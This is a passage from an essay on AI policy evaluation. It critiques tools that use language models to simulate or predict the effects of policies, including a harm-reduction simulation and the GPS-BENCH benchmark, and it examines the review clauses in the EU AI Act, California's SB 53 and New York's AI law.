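1. Members of the public suggest remedies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI.
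2. A language model rewrites each story as if a chosen set of remedies were in place.
3. A model adjusted to match ratings by members of the public scores both versions from 1 to 5 for how severe the harm is and how many people it affects.
4. A search program tries many combinations of remedies and keeps the ones with the best balance of harm reduction, cost and public support.

For political manipulation there are 31 possible remedies, and so 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, combinations. Severity has a weight of 0.65 and the number of people 0.35. If the remedies lower severity from 4 to 3 and the number of people from 4 to 3.5, the harm reduction is

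0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.825.

That number describes two stories. A language model determined how well the remedies worked when it rewrote the first story, and another model rated the result. If the first model tends to write happy endings, every remedy will look effective. The researchers estimated the costs themselves and agreed with each other only moderately. Barnett and colleagues say that they capture perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and they want policymakers to follow up promising options with ordinary evaluation. The method seems a reasonable way to choose what to study next.

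The third tool comes closest to real events. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can use information dated before a policy decision to predict whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of organisation or group it will affect, and whether each will gain or lose. It uses policies from before 2024 as examples and later ones as the test. Human annotators prepared 679 cases from public evidence such as lobbying disclosures and company filings. Checking predictions against such evidence is an improvement, since a review cited in the paper found that 15 of 35 earlier studies with simulated agents had checked only whether the behaviour looked plausible.

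The record of who gained and who lost is different from a measured effect. Le and colleagues use the example of the American restrictions of October 2022 on selling advanced chips to China. If a chipmaker's filing reports lower sales afterwards, an annotator can mark the company as a loser. But sales might have fallen without the restrictions, and the label doesn't rule that out. The label also gives only a direction, so a loss of $1 million counts the same as a loss of $1 billion. The list of affected groups leaves out anyone the record doesn't name, such as people who never learn that a rule protected them. The benchmark doesn't score predictions about wider changes, such as whether people became safer.

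| Tool | What it measures | What the researchers checked it against | Checked against measured effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carvão and colleagues' scoring | How closely a text matches a subject | Chatbots and subject labels | No |
| Barnett and colleagues' simulation | Perceived harm in rewritten stories | Ratings by members of the public | No |
| Le and colleagues' benchmark | Passage, affected groups and direction of impact | Public records | Partly, without a counterfactual |

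Gaikwad and colleagues ask whether a person can learn that AI influenced a decision, challenge the decision and have it corrected. Anyone can check this by reading the rules, without predicting effects or waiting for outcomes. In North Carolina, they found that state agencies must notify people about AI, but those people have no right to enforce this duty. It is useful to know what the state has promised, but this doesn't show how many wrong decisions it corrects, and a written promise may not lead to action. A review they cite was able to verify agencies' implementation of fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements.

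Governments may also want such tools for reasons other than learning. In *Analyse and rule*, Paul (2020) identifies three motives for analysing policies in advance: solving a problem, making an organisation look legitimate and gaining power over others. These motives can coexist. A minister who already wants a bill could commission a simulation, publish a score of 0.825 without the researchers' warnings about their tools, and let people mistake it for a forecast.

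### What review clauses ask for

When nobody can evaluate a rule beforehand, lawmakers could at least include a plan to evaluate it later. The main AI laws do require officials to conduct later reviews, but these mostly cover what officials and companies have done rather than the laws' effects.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, schedules the most reviews. By August 2028, the Commission must report on whether to change the list of high-risk uses, the transparency duties and the system of supervision. In that report, it must pay particular attention to the resources of national authorities, the penalties they impose, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and assess its enforcement by August 2031.

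Nearly everything on that list is an output or a resource. The article uses the words "impact and effectiveness", but they refer to voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk. The Commission could choose to estimate the effect of the binding duties in its 2029 report, but the article does not specify which outcome to measure or what comparison to use.

California's SB 53 requires less. The state's yearly incident report and a similar summary of whistleblowers' reports, which the attorney general must publish, only describe activity. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. This review could keep the threshold up to date without anyone checking whether the duties that apply above it do any good. New York's governor announced that the new state office would also publish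 yearly reports.

None of the three laws appears to set a date on which developers' duties expire. The closest provision is a time limit on the Commission's power to change parts of the EU Act, including the compute threshold, without a new law. That power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. If it lapsed, the duties would remain but be harder to adjust, which people worried about outdated rules would not want.

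A clause that required an estimate of effect would have to be more specific. For a duty to test models, it could require the regulator to measure how often covered models help with a fixed set of dangerous requests, starting before the duty takes effect. It would also specify a comparison group, such as companies exempted by a change in the threshold, and require the regulator to publish the margin of error. Some regulators would have to report that they could not estimate the effect, but that would still be more informative than a count of documents, because legislators would know that the effect was unknown.

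The law should also specify in advance what happens if the evaluation is inconclusive, which is likely when few companies are involved. A review clause keeps the rule in force unless legislators act, while an expiry clause ends it unless they renew it. In the example with gains of 10 and losses of 6, the rule is worth having on average, so it should stay in force if the evaluation is inconclusive. With gains of 6 and losses of 10, the rule was worth trying only for what the government could learn from it, so it should lapse if the government has learned nothing after a year and expects to learn nothing more.
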